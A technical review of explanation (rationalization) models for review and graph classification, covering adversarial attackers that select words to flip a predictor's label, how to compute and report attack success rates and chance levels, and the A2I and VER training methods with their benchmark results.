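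Carton and colleagues had used an adversary a year earlier for another purpose. Like the second predictor that enforces comprehensiveness, theirs is trained to recover the label from the unselected words. The aim is for the explanation to include every abusive phrase in a comment, not just enough to justify the label. Because abusive comments have more words removed, the adversary could infer the label from the gaps. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues gave about half the comments in each training batch the mask of another comment, pairing high abuse scores with low ones. Adding the adversary raised the model's recall of human-marked words from 49% to 58%, while precision stayed at 48%, and the rationale F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

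An adversary of this kind also penalizes a valid rationale when the rest of the review contains a second phrase that supports the same label. Such a phrase does not help Liu and colleagues' attacker, which must select evidence for the wrong label. Their attacker is therefore better than Carton and colleagues' adversary at testing content dependence, but worse at finding omissions.

### Why training may miss an attack

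In the existence argument, the attacker can be any function, but a real attacker is a particular network trained by gradient descent from random weights. Wäldchen and colleagues make a similar point about earlier theory, which assumed optimal players, and their own analysis relies instead on the relative strength of the two selectors. The predictor's wrong answer confirms that an attack succeeded, but a failed attack does not rule out that another selection would have worked.

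One obstacle is that the attacker must infer the label from the text. Its training loss uses the true label, but for a new review it receives only the text, so it must classify the review as negative before it can select the full stop. In the punctuation example, its success rate therefore equals its classification accuracy. An attacker that classifies 80% of reviews correctly will fool the predictor on 80% of them, even though a successful attack exists for every review. Chang and colleagues give their generators the true label as an input during training, and an attacker used only for diagnosis could receive it at test time too.

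Gradient descent can also get stuck when a code needs several words at once. Suppose that for a negative review the predictor gives the positive label a probability of 0.4 when it receives neither of two marks, 0.2 when it receives one, and 0.9 when it receives both. The attacker's losses are 0.92, 1.61 and 0.11. Adding either mark alone raises the loss, so training that starts with neither may never reach the pair that would fool the predictor. Freezing the predictor's weights doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from changing the selection one word at a time.

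Exhaustive search is possible only for very short selections. A review of 145 words has 145 one-word attacks, and running the predictor on each would show whether any works. With 14 words to select, there are about 10¹⁹ combinations. Training several attackers from different random starts and keeping the best attack on each review takes less computation than exhaustive search and reduces the number of successful attacks missed, though some may still be missed.

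### Choosing the attacker's design

Liu and colleagues build the attacker from the same parts as the generator, an encoder followed by a linear layer. The encoder is a recurrent network in the main experiments, and BERT or a graph network in others. Equal size makes the existence argument more practical, because reversing the generator's code shouldn't take an unlimited attacker. If the generator can learn to select a full stop when the review sounds positive, a network of the same kind can plausibly learn to select one when the review sounds negative. The attacker also uses the same learning rate, 0.0001, which Liu and colleagues found by tuning plain RNP. That rate may not suit the attacker's task, and a poorly chosen rate would make the predictor look robust.

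The attacker keeps the generator's sparsity penalty because, according to Liu and colleagues, attack rationales that resemble ordinary ones deceive the predictor more easily. Matching the length also makes a successful attack easier to interpret. A predictor trained on about 14 words per review may make odd predictions when given one word or 70, and those errors could come from the unusual length rather than a code. The penalty only encourages the target length, so the share of words the attacker selects still needs to be checked against the generator's.

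The attacker's training objective omits the coherence penalty because trivial patterns are often scattered through the text. An attacker that had to select an unbroken phrase might miss a code made of several full stops. Without the penalty, however, the attacker can also assemble words out of context. Chang and colleagues warned their crowd workers about this trick, using the example of "This is not bad" reduced to "This is bad". A predictor that labels the reduced sentence "negative" is correct. Training a second attacker with the coherence penalty would show how many of the successes depend on scattered words, although even a coherent attacker could select "bad" alone.

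The last choice is when to train the attacker. Liu and colleagues train it alongside the model, which shows how the success rate changes between epochs. But the predictor changes after every batch, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker has not yet adapted to the latest version. Training the attacker afterwards on a frozen model gives it a fixed target and allows as many epochs and restarts as needed. This also works for models that someone else has trained.

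A baseline in Chang and colleagues' experiments is close to this second arrangement. They froze a predictor trained on full texts, then trained one generator to raise the predictor's score for the positive class and another to raise its score for the negative class. Running the positive generator on negative reviews and the negative generator on positive reviews would turn them into attackers, and neither would have to infer its target class. Chang and colleagues trained these generators directly on the evaluation reviews, which they could do because the procedure needs no labels. An attacker trained this way should find more of the attacks that exist, but its success rate would not be comparable with that of an attacker run on new reviews.

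Freezing the model matters most when the predictor has trained against an attacker, as it does in A2I. If that attacker then fails, the predictor may have learned to resist only the selections that attacker made. A new attacker, trained from scratch on the frozen predictor, can look for other selections.

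## Calculating the success rate and its chance level

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs for which the predictor, given the attack rationale, outputs the attacker's target label. For N texts it is

ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1[Ŷ_A = Y_A],

where Ŷ_A is the class to which the predictor gives the highest probability and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With two classes the target is simply the wrong label, so Liu and colleagues count a success whenever f_p(f_a(X)) = 1 − Y. In the punctuation example, the attacker succeeds on all 200 reviews and the ASR is 100%.

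### Which inputs to count

This formula includes texts that the predictor already misclassifies from the generator's rationale. Work on other kinds of attack often excludes such inputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses both conventions for image classifiers. It divides by all inputs when the attack aims at a particular class, and only by the inputs classified correctly before the attack when any error counts as success. With two classes these goals are the same, but the two formulas can still give different rates. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies attacks on the audio input of models that also process images and text, counts only predictions that were originally correct, so that the model's ordinary errors don't inflate the rate.

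A worked example in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library, shows how much the convention matters. A film-review classifier got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before any attack. The attack ran on the other 157 and succeeded on 128, which left 29 correct. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses yet another definition, the drop in accuracy. Applied to the same counts, the definitions give:

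| Definition of ASR | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among inputs classified correctly before the attack | 128 / 157 | 81.5% |
| Wrong predictions among all inputs after the attack | (128 + 43) / 200 | 85.5% |
| Drop in accuracy | 78.5% − 14.5% | 64.0 points |

Only the first of these is TextAttack's own success rate.

For a rationalization model, leaving out misclassified inputs also changes the chance level. Suppose a predictor answers "positive" whatever words it receives, and the data contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The attack "succeeds" on the 100 negative reviews, so the ASR over all inputs is 50%. But the predictor had already misclassified those reviews before the attack. Excluding them lowers the ASR to 0%, which makes the predictor appear perfectly robust even though it ignores its input.

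Excluding misclassified reviews also makes two models harder to compare, because each model misclassifies different reviews. It therefore seems better to calculate the main success rate over all inputs and report the rate over correctly classified inputs beside it. In a comparison of two models, the second rate should cover only the reviews that both classify correctly.

The problem *SoundBreak* raises about ordinary errors still applies. An attacker that copied the generator's selection would have an ASR equal to the model's error rate. RNP has an accuracy of 86.3% on beer appearance at a sparsity of 19.8%, so the ASR would be 13.7% without any attack.

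*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports a baseline of this kind for attacks that plant false passages in the documents a language model consults. With Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the attacker's target answer appeared in 19% of runs without planted passages, 80% with one and 100% with five. On another set, the figures were 5%, 72% and 98%. Without the rates for runs with no planted passages, readers could not tell how much the attack had added.

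A second useful baseline is random selection, which shows how often the predictor gives the target label when the words are not chosen to produce it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares the real attack with a random one that gets about as many tries as the real attack makes queries, and counts the random attack as successful if any try works. A trained attacker makes only one selection per review, so the matching baseline is one random selection of the same length.

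If several attackers run and the best result on each review counts, the success rate depends partly on the number of tries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, recommends counting this way, since an input is vulnerable if any attack works on it. But if the predictor's answer varies haphazardly with the selected words, so that each selection has an independent 50% chance of producing the target, at least one of five attackers will succeed on 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of the reviews. A predictor that always gives the same answer stays at 50% on balanced data with any number of attackers. Scoring five random selections per review in the same way would show how much of the combined rate comes from having more tries.

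### Two classes and their balance

With two classes, the overall ASR is an average of the rates for the two classes, weighted by their size. If π is the share of positive texts,

ASR = π · P(predict 0 | Y=1) + (1 − π) · P(predict 1 | Y=0),

where both predictions are made from attack rationales. The first probability is the success rate on positive texts and the second is the success rate on negative ones.

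The chance level is the ASR of a predictor whose answer is unrelated to the true label. Suppose it answers "positive" with probability q whichever class the text belongs to. It then gives the wrong answer to a share 1 − q of positive texts and q of negative ones, so

chance ASR = π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q.

This is 50% for every q if the classes are balanced, and otherwise only when q is one half. A predictor that always answers "positive" (q = 1) has an ASR of 1 − π, and one that always answers "negative" (q = 0) has an ASR of π.

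Liu and colleagues treat a rate near 50% as close to random classification. They don't give chance levels for their separate datasets, but these follow from the class counts:

| Reviews | Positive / negative | ASR if always "positive" | ASR if always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, training | 16,891 / 16,891 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Appearance, development | 6,628 / 2,103 | 24.1% | 75.9% |
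| Appearance, annotated | 923 / 13 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Aroma, development | 6,579 / 2,218 | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| Aroma, annotated | 848 / 29 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Palate, development | 6,740 / 2,000 | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Palate, annotated | 785 / 20 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Hotel location, annotated | 104 / 96 | 48.0% | 52.0% |

On the annotated appearance reviews, a predictor that ignores the words can have an ASR as low as 1.4% or as high as 98.6%. If it answers "positive" 60% of the time regardless of the label, its ASR is 40.3% on those reviews but still 50% on the training reviews.

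Imbalance can also make a predictor that relies on content look as if it relies on a code. For example, a predictor might answer "positive" only when it receives the earlier phrase of praise, which occurs in 2% of negative reviews. The attacker can get "negative" from every positive review by selecting neutral words, but "positive" from only 2% of the negative ones. This predictor's ASR is 51% on balanced data and 98.6% on the annotated appearance reviews.

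The unweighted mean of the two class-wise rates removes the effect of class imbalance. If a predictor's answer is unrelated to the label, this mean is [(1 − q) + q] / 2, or 50%, for any values of π and q. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against systems that recognize targets in radar images, also averages its success rate over classes, but it counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

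A paper should give both class-wise rates as well as their mean, because the mean can conceal a strong default answer. The predictor in the last example has such a default, with class-wise rates of 100% and 2% and a mean of 51%, but a predictor with 51% for both classes would have the same mean.

### More than two classes

With n classes, an attack can make the predictor give a wrong label without hitting the target. Suppose the classes are balanced, the target is drawn evenly from the wrong classes, and the predictor always outputs class c. The true label differs from c with probability (n − 1)/n, which is the chance of an error. When it does differ, c is the target with probability 1/(n − 1). The chance of hitting the target is therefore

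(n − 1)/n · 1/(n − 1) = 1/n.

The same holds for any mixture of answers that is unrelated to the label and the target. For two classes both chance levels are 50%. For three, they are 33.3% for the target and 66.7% for any error:

| Situation with three balanced classes | Target hit | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's answer is unrelated to the label | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every attack causes an error, but the attacker doesn't know the target | 50% | 100% |
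| Every attack produces the target label | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the limit for Liu and colleagues' attacker, as the previous section explained. A target rate of 50% could then mean that every prediction was wrong, or that an attacker knew the target and succeeded half the time. The rate for any wrong label helps tell these cases apart.

Liu and colleagues' GOODMotif data consist of graphs rather than texts and have three classes. RNP's average accuracy on them is 62.1%, so a copy of the generator's selection would cause an error 37.9% of the time and match a randomly drawn wrong target class about 19% of the time. The target rate and the error rate therefore need separate baselines here as well.

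Class imbalance changes both chance levels. If the three classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, a predictor that always outputs the largest class is wrong 40% of the time and hits the target 20% of the time. For one that always outputs the smallest class, these rates are 90% and 45%. Calculating each rate separately for each true class and then averaging across the three classes restores the chance levels of 66.7% and 33.3%.

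### What the hard label hides

The ASR uses only the predicted class, so with two classes, an attack counts as a success whether the predictor gives the target label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If the probability is 0.49 for every attack rationale, the ASR is 0%. If a small change in the predictor's weights raises every probability to 0.51, the ASR becomes 100%. This sensitivity matters especially for A2I, whose neutral-answer training is meant to keep these probabilities near 0.5.

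The average probability of the target label would change only from 0.49 to 0.51, which reflects the small change much better. But very different predictors can have the same average. One that gives the target 0.99 on half the reviews and 0.01 on the other half averages 0.5, as does one that gives 0.5 every time. Reporting the share of attacks in which the target's probability exceeds, say, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 helps to distinguish them. The same shares for the predictor's chosen label on ordinary rationales would show whether it is less confident than usual under attack.

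### Sampling error and variation between training runs

An ASR measured on a few hundred reviews is an estimate of the rate on similar reviews in general. If the reviews are a random sample, its 95% margin is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the measured rate. At 50%, where the margin is largest, it is 3.2 percentage points for the 936 annotated appearance reviews and 6.9 points for the 200 in an annotated hotel set. For the 8,731 appearance reviews in the development set, it is about 1 point.

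The mean of the class-wise rates can be much less certain. When both rates are 50%, its margin of error is about 14 points on the annotated appearance reviews, because only 13 of them are negative, and 1.2 points on the development set. Calculating the ASR requires class labels but no human annotation of rationales, so the development set can replace the small, imbalanced annotated set. It is the better choice, provided that nobody has used it to tune the attacker.

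The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the attack fails on all 13 negative reviews, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a true success rate of 20% would produce 13 failures about 5% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes earlier warnings that comparisons based on small evaluations are unreliable. Comparing two rates involves more uncertainty than estimating one. If two models each have an ASR near 50% on separate samples of 200 reviews, the margin of error for the difference is 9.8 percentage points.

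Testing both models on the same 200 reviews usually gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples, because only the reviews on which the outcomes differ affect the result. Suppose the attack succeeds only against model A on 30 reviews and only against model B on 14. The attack's success rate is then 8 percentage points higher against model A, with a margin of error of about 6.4 points. With separate samples, the same difference would be within the margin of error.

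These margins cover only the variation from sampling different reviews, with the generator, predictor and attacker held fixed. Retraining from another random seed may produce a different code, or none, and testing the first model on more reviews won't show whether it does.

Liu and colleagues use one seed for all their text experiments, arguing that several datasets and sparsity levels are enough to show that the improvements aren't due to chance. Results from several settings can support a general pattern, but a single seed gives no estimate of how much the ASR would vary within any one setting. Their graph experiments use five seeds, and on GOODMotif, RNP's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. This implies a margin of error of about 3.8 points for the five-run average. The ASR may vary more or less than accuracy does.

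The model and the attacker also need separate repetitions. Training several attackers against one frozen model shows how reliably the search finds attacks. Training several models shows how often the training method produces a vulnerable predictor. Reports should include the individual results alongside the average, because the average can be far from all of them. For example, if five models had ASRs of 95%, 96%, 50%, 94% and 52%, their average would be 77%.

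### What to report

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about the relative safety of AI systems rest on success rates that are not comparable. Their main example is jailbreaking, or getting a language model to bypass its safety restrictions, but the details that make rates comparable matter here too. Dong and colleagues found that even the ranking of two defenses could change with the size of the permitted alteration or the number of attack steps. For a rationalization model, the share of words selected and the length of the attacker's training are the obvious equivalents. A report of an ASR should state:

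- which reviews it covers, how many belong to each class, and whether the attacker trained on them or received their true labels at test time
- what counts as a success, and whether the rate includes inputs that the model already misclassifies
- the rate for each class and their unweighted mean, with the chance level; for more than two classes, the rates for hitting the target and for causing any error
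- the model's accuracy on the generator's rationales, and the success rates of the generator's own selections and of random selections of the same length
- the average probability of the target label and the share of attacks above a few thresholds
- the attacker's architecture and learning rate, the share of words it actually selects, and whether it has a coherence penalty
- whether the attacker trained alongside the model or against a frozen copy, for how many epochs, and whether doubling that number raises the rate
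- how many attackers ran and whether the figure is their average or the best result on each review
- the epoch from which the figure comes, and how it was chosen
- the sampling margin and, separately, the result of every training run

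## Training the predictor to stay neutral on the attacker's selections

The attack test only measures the predictor, but Liu and colleagues' full method, A2I (Attack to Inspection and Instruction), also trains it on the attack rationales. The predictor learns to give every class the same probability when it receives an attack rationale. Liu and colleagues call this step "instruction", but "neutral-answer training" describes it better. It is meant to make a code less useful and so push the generator to select real evidence.

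### The added loss

The predictor keeps its ordinary loss on the generator's rationales and gains a second term for the attack rationales:

min over θ_g, θ_p of H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) + min over θ_p of H_c([1/n, …, 1/n], f_p(Z_A)).

Here n is the number of classes. With two classes, if the predictor assigns probability p to the positive label, the second term is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is 1.20 at p = 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. The term does not depend on the review's true label.

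The correct prediction for a trivial pattern is P(Y), the share of each class in the data. The training sets are balanced, so the target is an even split. If 80% of the reviews were positive, the target would be 80% positive, and an even split would teach the predictor to treat a full stop as mild evidence for the negative class. The two terms have equal weight, so A2I adds no new setting to tune.

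Training alternates between the networks as in the attack test, with the second term added to the update of the generator and predictor. This term also depends on the attacker's parameters, because the attacker produced Z_A. If the term's gradient reached the attacker, it would train the attacker to select words on which the predictor is already neutral, such as "the". The loss would then fall without removing the code. Detaching Z_A from the attacker prevents this.

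The generator is not involved in producing Z_A. In RNP, the second term therefore affects the generator only indirectly, by changing how the predictor scores the generator's selections.

### The effect on the punctuation code

In the punctuation example, the generator selects full stops from 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, and the attacker selects them from all 100 negative reviews. The predictor now receives a full stop 200 times in each pass through the data. The target is "positive" 90 times, "negative" 10 times and an even split 100 times. The probability of "positive" that minimizes the loss is the average target, (90 + 0 + 50)/200, or 0.7. For a comma it is 0.3.

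The code is weaker, but the predictor still predicts "positive" from a full stop, and the attacker still succeeds on all 200 reviews. Liu and colleagues describe the second term as moving the predictor from P(Y|T, g) to P(Y), but as long as the generator keeps using the code, the predictor's probability moves only halfway, from 0.9 to 0.7 rather than to 0.5.

What changes more is the generator's incentive:

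| | Without neutral-answer training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for a full stop | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Loss for a full stop in a positive review | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Loss for a comma in a positive review | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Average loss of the code | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The difference between the full stop and the comma falls from 2.2 to 0.85, so the generator has less to gain from sharpening the code. A meaningful phrase also beats the code's average loss once the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.64, down from 0.72.

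The code disappears only if the generator switches to phrases. The predictor then receives full stops only from the attacker, always with the neutral target, and its probability for them falls to 0.5. But a phrase that the predictor has never learned also has a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, still worse than 0.44. Neutral-answer training may therefore fail to stop a model from selecting punctuation once it consistently does so. It is more likely to work early in training, before the code has much advantage over the alternatives. At the initial 55/45 split, it halves the difference in loss that drives the code, from 0.20 to 0.10.

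### Reviews with evidence for both labels

One objection to training the predictor to stay neutral is that the attacker may find real evidence. A negative review of a beer's appearance can still praise its color. If the attacker selects that praise, the training seems to teach the predictor to ignore praise.

Liu and colleagues answer this with a short derivation. Let r₊ be a piece of positive evidence that occurs in a share P₁ of positive texts and P₂ of negative texts, with N texts in each class. The generator selects r₊ from the positive texts and the attacker selects it from the negative ones. If p is the probability of "positive" that the predictor gives to r₊, its total loss on this evidence is

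L = −N·P₁ ln p − ½N·P₂ [ln p + ln(1 − p)],

and the derivative is

dL/dp = −N(P₁ + ½P₂)/p + ½N·P₂/(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the derivative is −2N·P₁, which is negative, so training raises p from an undecided start. It stops where the derivative is zero:

f_p(r₊) = (P₁ + ½P₂)/(P₁ + P₂) = 1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂).

The middle expression is again an average of the targets, here 1 and one half, weighted by P₁ and P₂. If the evidence occurs in 90% of positive texts and 30% of negative ones, the predictor converges to 1 − 0.3/2.4, or 0.875. If the evidence never occurs in negative texts, the value is 1. Liu and colleagues assume that positive evidence is at least as common in positive texts as in negative ones (P₁ ≥ P₂), so the value is at least 0.75.

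The derivation needs several other assumptions:

- The classes are the same size.
- The predictor can set its answer to r₊ independently of its answers to other selections, and training reaches the minimum.
- The generator selects r₊ from every positive text that contains it and from no negative text, while the attacker does the reverse.

The last of these is the least realistic. A positive review often contains several phrases of praise, and the generator may select a particular one only occasionally. If it selects r₊ from a tenth of the positive texts that contain it, P₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and the predictor converges to about 0.62. The limit of 0.75 holds only if the generator selects the phrase from positive texts at least as often as the attacker selects it from negative ones. Generator mistakes also lower the value. When P₁ = P₂ and the generator also selects r₊ from half of the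 negative texts that contain it, the predictor converges to 0.6.

The derivation also does not depend on what r₊ means. It applies equally to a full stop, for which P₁ = P₂ = 1. A perfect punctuation code therefore also converges to 0.75, and the lower limit that protects real evidence protects this code too.

However, the formula favors evidence that is rare in the other class. With the neutral term, the phrase has a probability of 0.875 and a loss of 0.13, while the full stop has a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.29. Without the term, both would reach a probability of 1 under the same ideal conditions, so the loss would not favor the phrase. This seems a better argument for A2I than the 0.75 limit, though it only compares the two end points and doesn't show that training moves the generator from the full stop to the phrase.

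Liu and colleagues add two informal arguments. First, if the label depends on strong sentiment, the attacker will tend to find weak sentiment of the opposite kind, and neutral answers to it should steer the generator towards the strong sentiment. Second, if the model is judging a beer's appearance and the reviewer likes the appearance but not the taste, the attacker will select the complaint about taste. A neutral answer is then correct, because the complaint is irrelevant to appearance. This second argument fits the counterfactual rationales that Chang and colleagues collected, some of which came from the wrong aspect. If the argument is right, A2I could improve rationales even in a model that has no code.

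### Results on reviews and graphs

Liu and colleagues add A2I both to RNP and to FR, which they describe as the strongest earlier remedy for degeneration. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the generator and predictor a shared encoder but separate final layers. They had found that RNP produced its best rationales when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's, which suggests that the predictor normally adapts too quickly to poor selections. A shared encoder can't adapt only to the selected fragments, because it also has to process the full text for the generator.

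Liu, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that, at the optimum, the shared encoder gives all uninformative rationales the same representation. The predictor could then not distinguish a full stop from a comma. But they infer that the mask is unchanged because the prediction is unchanged, and two different masks can lead to the same prediction. FR can also fail in practice, as Ruggeri and Signorelli showed by training it from a bad starting point.

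The rationale F1 scores in the A2I paper are:

| Task and approximate sparsity | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer appearance, 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Beer appearance, 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Beer aroma, 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer aroma, 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Beer aroma, 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
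| Beer palate, 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Beer palate, 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Beer palate, 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel location, 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service, 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness, 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I improves the F1 score in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 5.2 points over RNP and 2.5 over FR. Accuracy doesn't seem to suffer. For RNP, it stays the same or rises in all nine beer settings, by up to 5.5 points. On hotel service, it drops from 97.5% to 97.0%, while F1 rises by 13.6 points, the largest improvement in the table.

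Some of the F1 gains come from selecting more words. On beer appearance at 10%, RNP selects 10.1% of the text and RNP with A2I selects 10.8%. If the longer selection were cut to 10.1% at the same precision, its F1 would be about 55, so roughly 2.5 of the 9 points come from length. On beer palate at 10%, the selection grows from 9.3% to 10.9% while precision falls from 68.6% to 66.3%. If this selection were cut to 9.3% at the same precision, its F1 would be about 57, lower than RNP's 58.7.

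When the encoder is BERT, a pretrained language model, and sparsity is 10%, A2I raises FR's F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. There are no BERT results for RNP with A2I, but plain RNP's scores, taken from an earlier paper, are 20.0, 27.6 and 22.8. All of these scores are far below those with small recurrent encoders, so a larger encoder does not by itself produce better rationales.

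In the graph experiments, the generator selects nodes instead of words. The averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets, are:

| Dataset | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 36.4 (3.8) | 40.0 (2.5) | 39.6 (5.2) | 42.3 (3.0) |
| GOODMotif | 43.2 (3.6) | 44.6 (2.5) | 44.3 (3.6) | 46.1 (3.9) |

All four differences favor A2I, but none is conclusive on its own. The largest, 3.6 points for RNP on BA2Motifs, has a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points if the runs are independent.

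### Five seeds instead of one

The text results come from a single seed, so the table of reviews can't show how much of each gain is luck. Another paper from much the same group helps here. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), include A2I as a baseline for a new method, VER, and run everything with five seeds at a sparsity of about 15%. Their F1 scores, again with standard deviations, are:

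| Task | RNP | A2I | VER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 67.1 (1.3) | 72.0 (1.5) |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 67.6 (2.5) | 70.0 (3.1) |
| Beer palate | 51.2 (4.0) | 55.8 (4.1) | 59.9 (4.7) |
| Hotel location | 52.6 (1.9) | 53.1 (2.2) | 56.1 (0.4) |
| Hotel service | 46.8 (1.4) | 47.1 (1.5) | 48.0 (0.6) |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 36.5 (0.7) | 38.3 (0.7) |

A2I's gains over RNP now range from 0.3 to 4.6 points and average about 1.5. Each gain is less than twice its standard error. But all six are positive, which would happen only once in 64 times if A2I made no difference and the tasks were independent. So A2I probably helps, but by much less than the single-seed results suggest.

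The change is most striking for hotel service, where a gain of 13.6 points becomes 0.3. In the original comparison, Liu and colleagues took RNP's score of 33.5 from the FR paper instead of running RNP themselves. The RNP model in the FR paper selected 11.0% of the text with a precision of 34.2%, while RNP in the five-seed study selected 15.3% with a precision of 41.0%. Longer selections are normally less precise, so the 33.5 may come from an unusually poor run or a weaker setup.

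A2I may also make results vary less between seeds. On aroma, the standard deviation is 10.4 points for RNP and 2.5 for A2I, perhaps because A2I prevented one or two bad runs rather than improving every run. This would fit with only some seeds leading to a code. But the spread does not shrink in the same way on palate or the hotel tasks, and five runs are too few to be sure.

### Randomly changing the rationale

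VER (vicinal evaluation rationalization) tries to improve the predictor without an attacker. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that after about 100 epochs of RNP training on beer appearance, only two selected words changed on average from one iteration to the next. The predictor therefore trains on a very narrow set of selections, much as in interlocking.

Training the predictor on entirely random selections did not solve this. The researchers trained a predictor that way for 300 epochs, then froze it and trained a generator against it, but the model didn't work at all. They attribute the failure to noise, since about 82% of the words in an appearance review lie outside the annotated passage.

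As a compromise, VER drops each selected word with a probability of 0.3 during training and adds the same number of unselected words at random. A 14-word rationale, for example, loses about four words and gains as many others from the same review. The predictor then learns to predict the true label from the altered rationale.

In the earlier *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), Storek, Subbiah and McKeown replace unimportant words in the rationale with words from a vocabulary, trying to avoid words that strongly indicate a label. Liu, Deng and colleagues object that the new words may still carry meaning. If those words lead to a good prediction, the generator gets credit for an original selection that did not contain them.

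Both methods change the words and keep the true label, whereas A2I keeps the attacker's words and changes the target. This difference matters a lot when the generator uses punctuation as a code. Suppose VER replaces 30% of the single full stops in the example. Of the 100 that the generator selected, 63 from positive reviews and 7 from negative ones remain, so a full stop still indicates "positive" with a probability of 0.9. Random replacements add a few full stops from both classes, which lowers this slightly. The predictor also trains on some other words, which could help the generator move to a better selection, but it isn't trained to ignore the full stop.

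VER nevertheless has a higher average F1 than A2I on all six tasks. It also makes the predictor more accurate on human-annotated rationales, which RNP's predictor sometimes classifies less accurately than the generator's own selections. But Liu, Deng and colleagues report no attack success rate for VER, and F1 is not a substitute, because a generator can select the right passage while the predictor still responds to a code within it. Training a new attacker against a frozen VER predictor would directly test whether the predictor responds to such codes.

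## Interpreting high, near-chance and low success rates

Liu, Deng and colleagues did not attack VER, but their A2I paper reports success rates for RNP with and without neutral-answer training. They used the three beer aspects at sparsity levels of about 10%, 20% and 30%, nine settings in all. In each setting, they trained one attacker alongside plain RNP and another alongside RNP with A2I.

At 20% sparsity, plain RNP's success rate is described as "remarkably high" on all three aspects. With A2I, the rate stays around 50%. The rates appear as curves, without a table of values. An appendix adds the curves for 10% and 30% sparsity without further comment.

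Liu and colleagues don't state whether the curves come from the training, development or annotated reviews, which affects what a rate of 50% means. On imbalanced data, very different pairs of class-wise rates can produce the same overall rate:

| Beer appearance reviews | Share positive | Possible mean of the class-wise rates if the overall ASR is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 50.0% | 50% |
| Development | 75.9% | 33% to 67% |
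| Annotated | 98.6% | 25% to 75% |

A predictor that assigns the same label to every attack rationale would have an ASR of 50% only on balanced data. The rate is near 50% for all three aspects, so the simplest explanations are that the curves come from balanced data or that the predictor's labels were evenly divided. The high rates for plain RNP are harder to judge, because a predictor could reach such a rate on the annotated reviews by always predicting "negative".

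### What the two curves support

Liu and colleagues conclude from the high attack success rate that RNP's predictor has learned trivial patterns, which the attacker has found. They conclude from the rate near 50% that the attacker can find only neutral patterns once A2I has trained the predictor. In a summary for general readers, they describe the attack as a way to "audit and mitigate" correlations that explanation methods add to clean data.

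Plain RNP and RNP with A2I have the same architecture and data and differ only in the neutral-answer loss, so the lower attack success rate with A2I suggests that this loss changes how the predictor responds to the attacker's selections. The comparison doesn't show why the attacks on plain RNP succeeded. One would need to know how many of those successes came from trivial patterns to call the test an audit.

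### Other causes of a high rate

An attacker can succeed by finding real evidence for the wrong label. For example, the review from which RNP selected only a full stop is labelled positive for appearance, yet it describes the beer as "murky" with a "low head". If the attacker selected those words and the predictor predicted "negative", many readers would agree with that prediction. Another positive review in the same paper describes the beer's head as "not all that well retained".

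The evidence may also concern another aspect, such as the complaints about taste that Liu and colleagues expect the attacker to select. Plain RNP doesn't teach the predictor to ignore such complaints, so they could explain part of the high rate. The crowd workers in Chang and colleagues' study knew no code, yet they guessed the wrong sentiment for 59% to 69% of the counterfactual selections. Chang and colleagues' adversary differs from Liu and colleagues' attacker, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a success rate of 65% would still be weak evidence of a code.

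A third cause is error on unfamiliar input. RNP's predictor trains only on the text the generator selects, so it isn't trained to label other words correctly. Suppose the generator almost always selects remarks about color. If the attacker selects "hay", "pepper" and "orange", the predictor still has to give a label, and the attacker can use gradients to find combinations that happen to produce the wrong one. The generator never used these words as a signal, so the wrong label would be an accident of training rather than a code.

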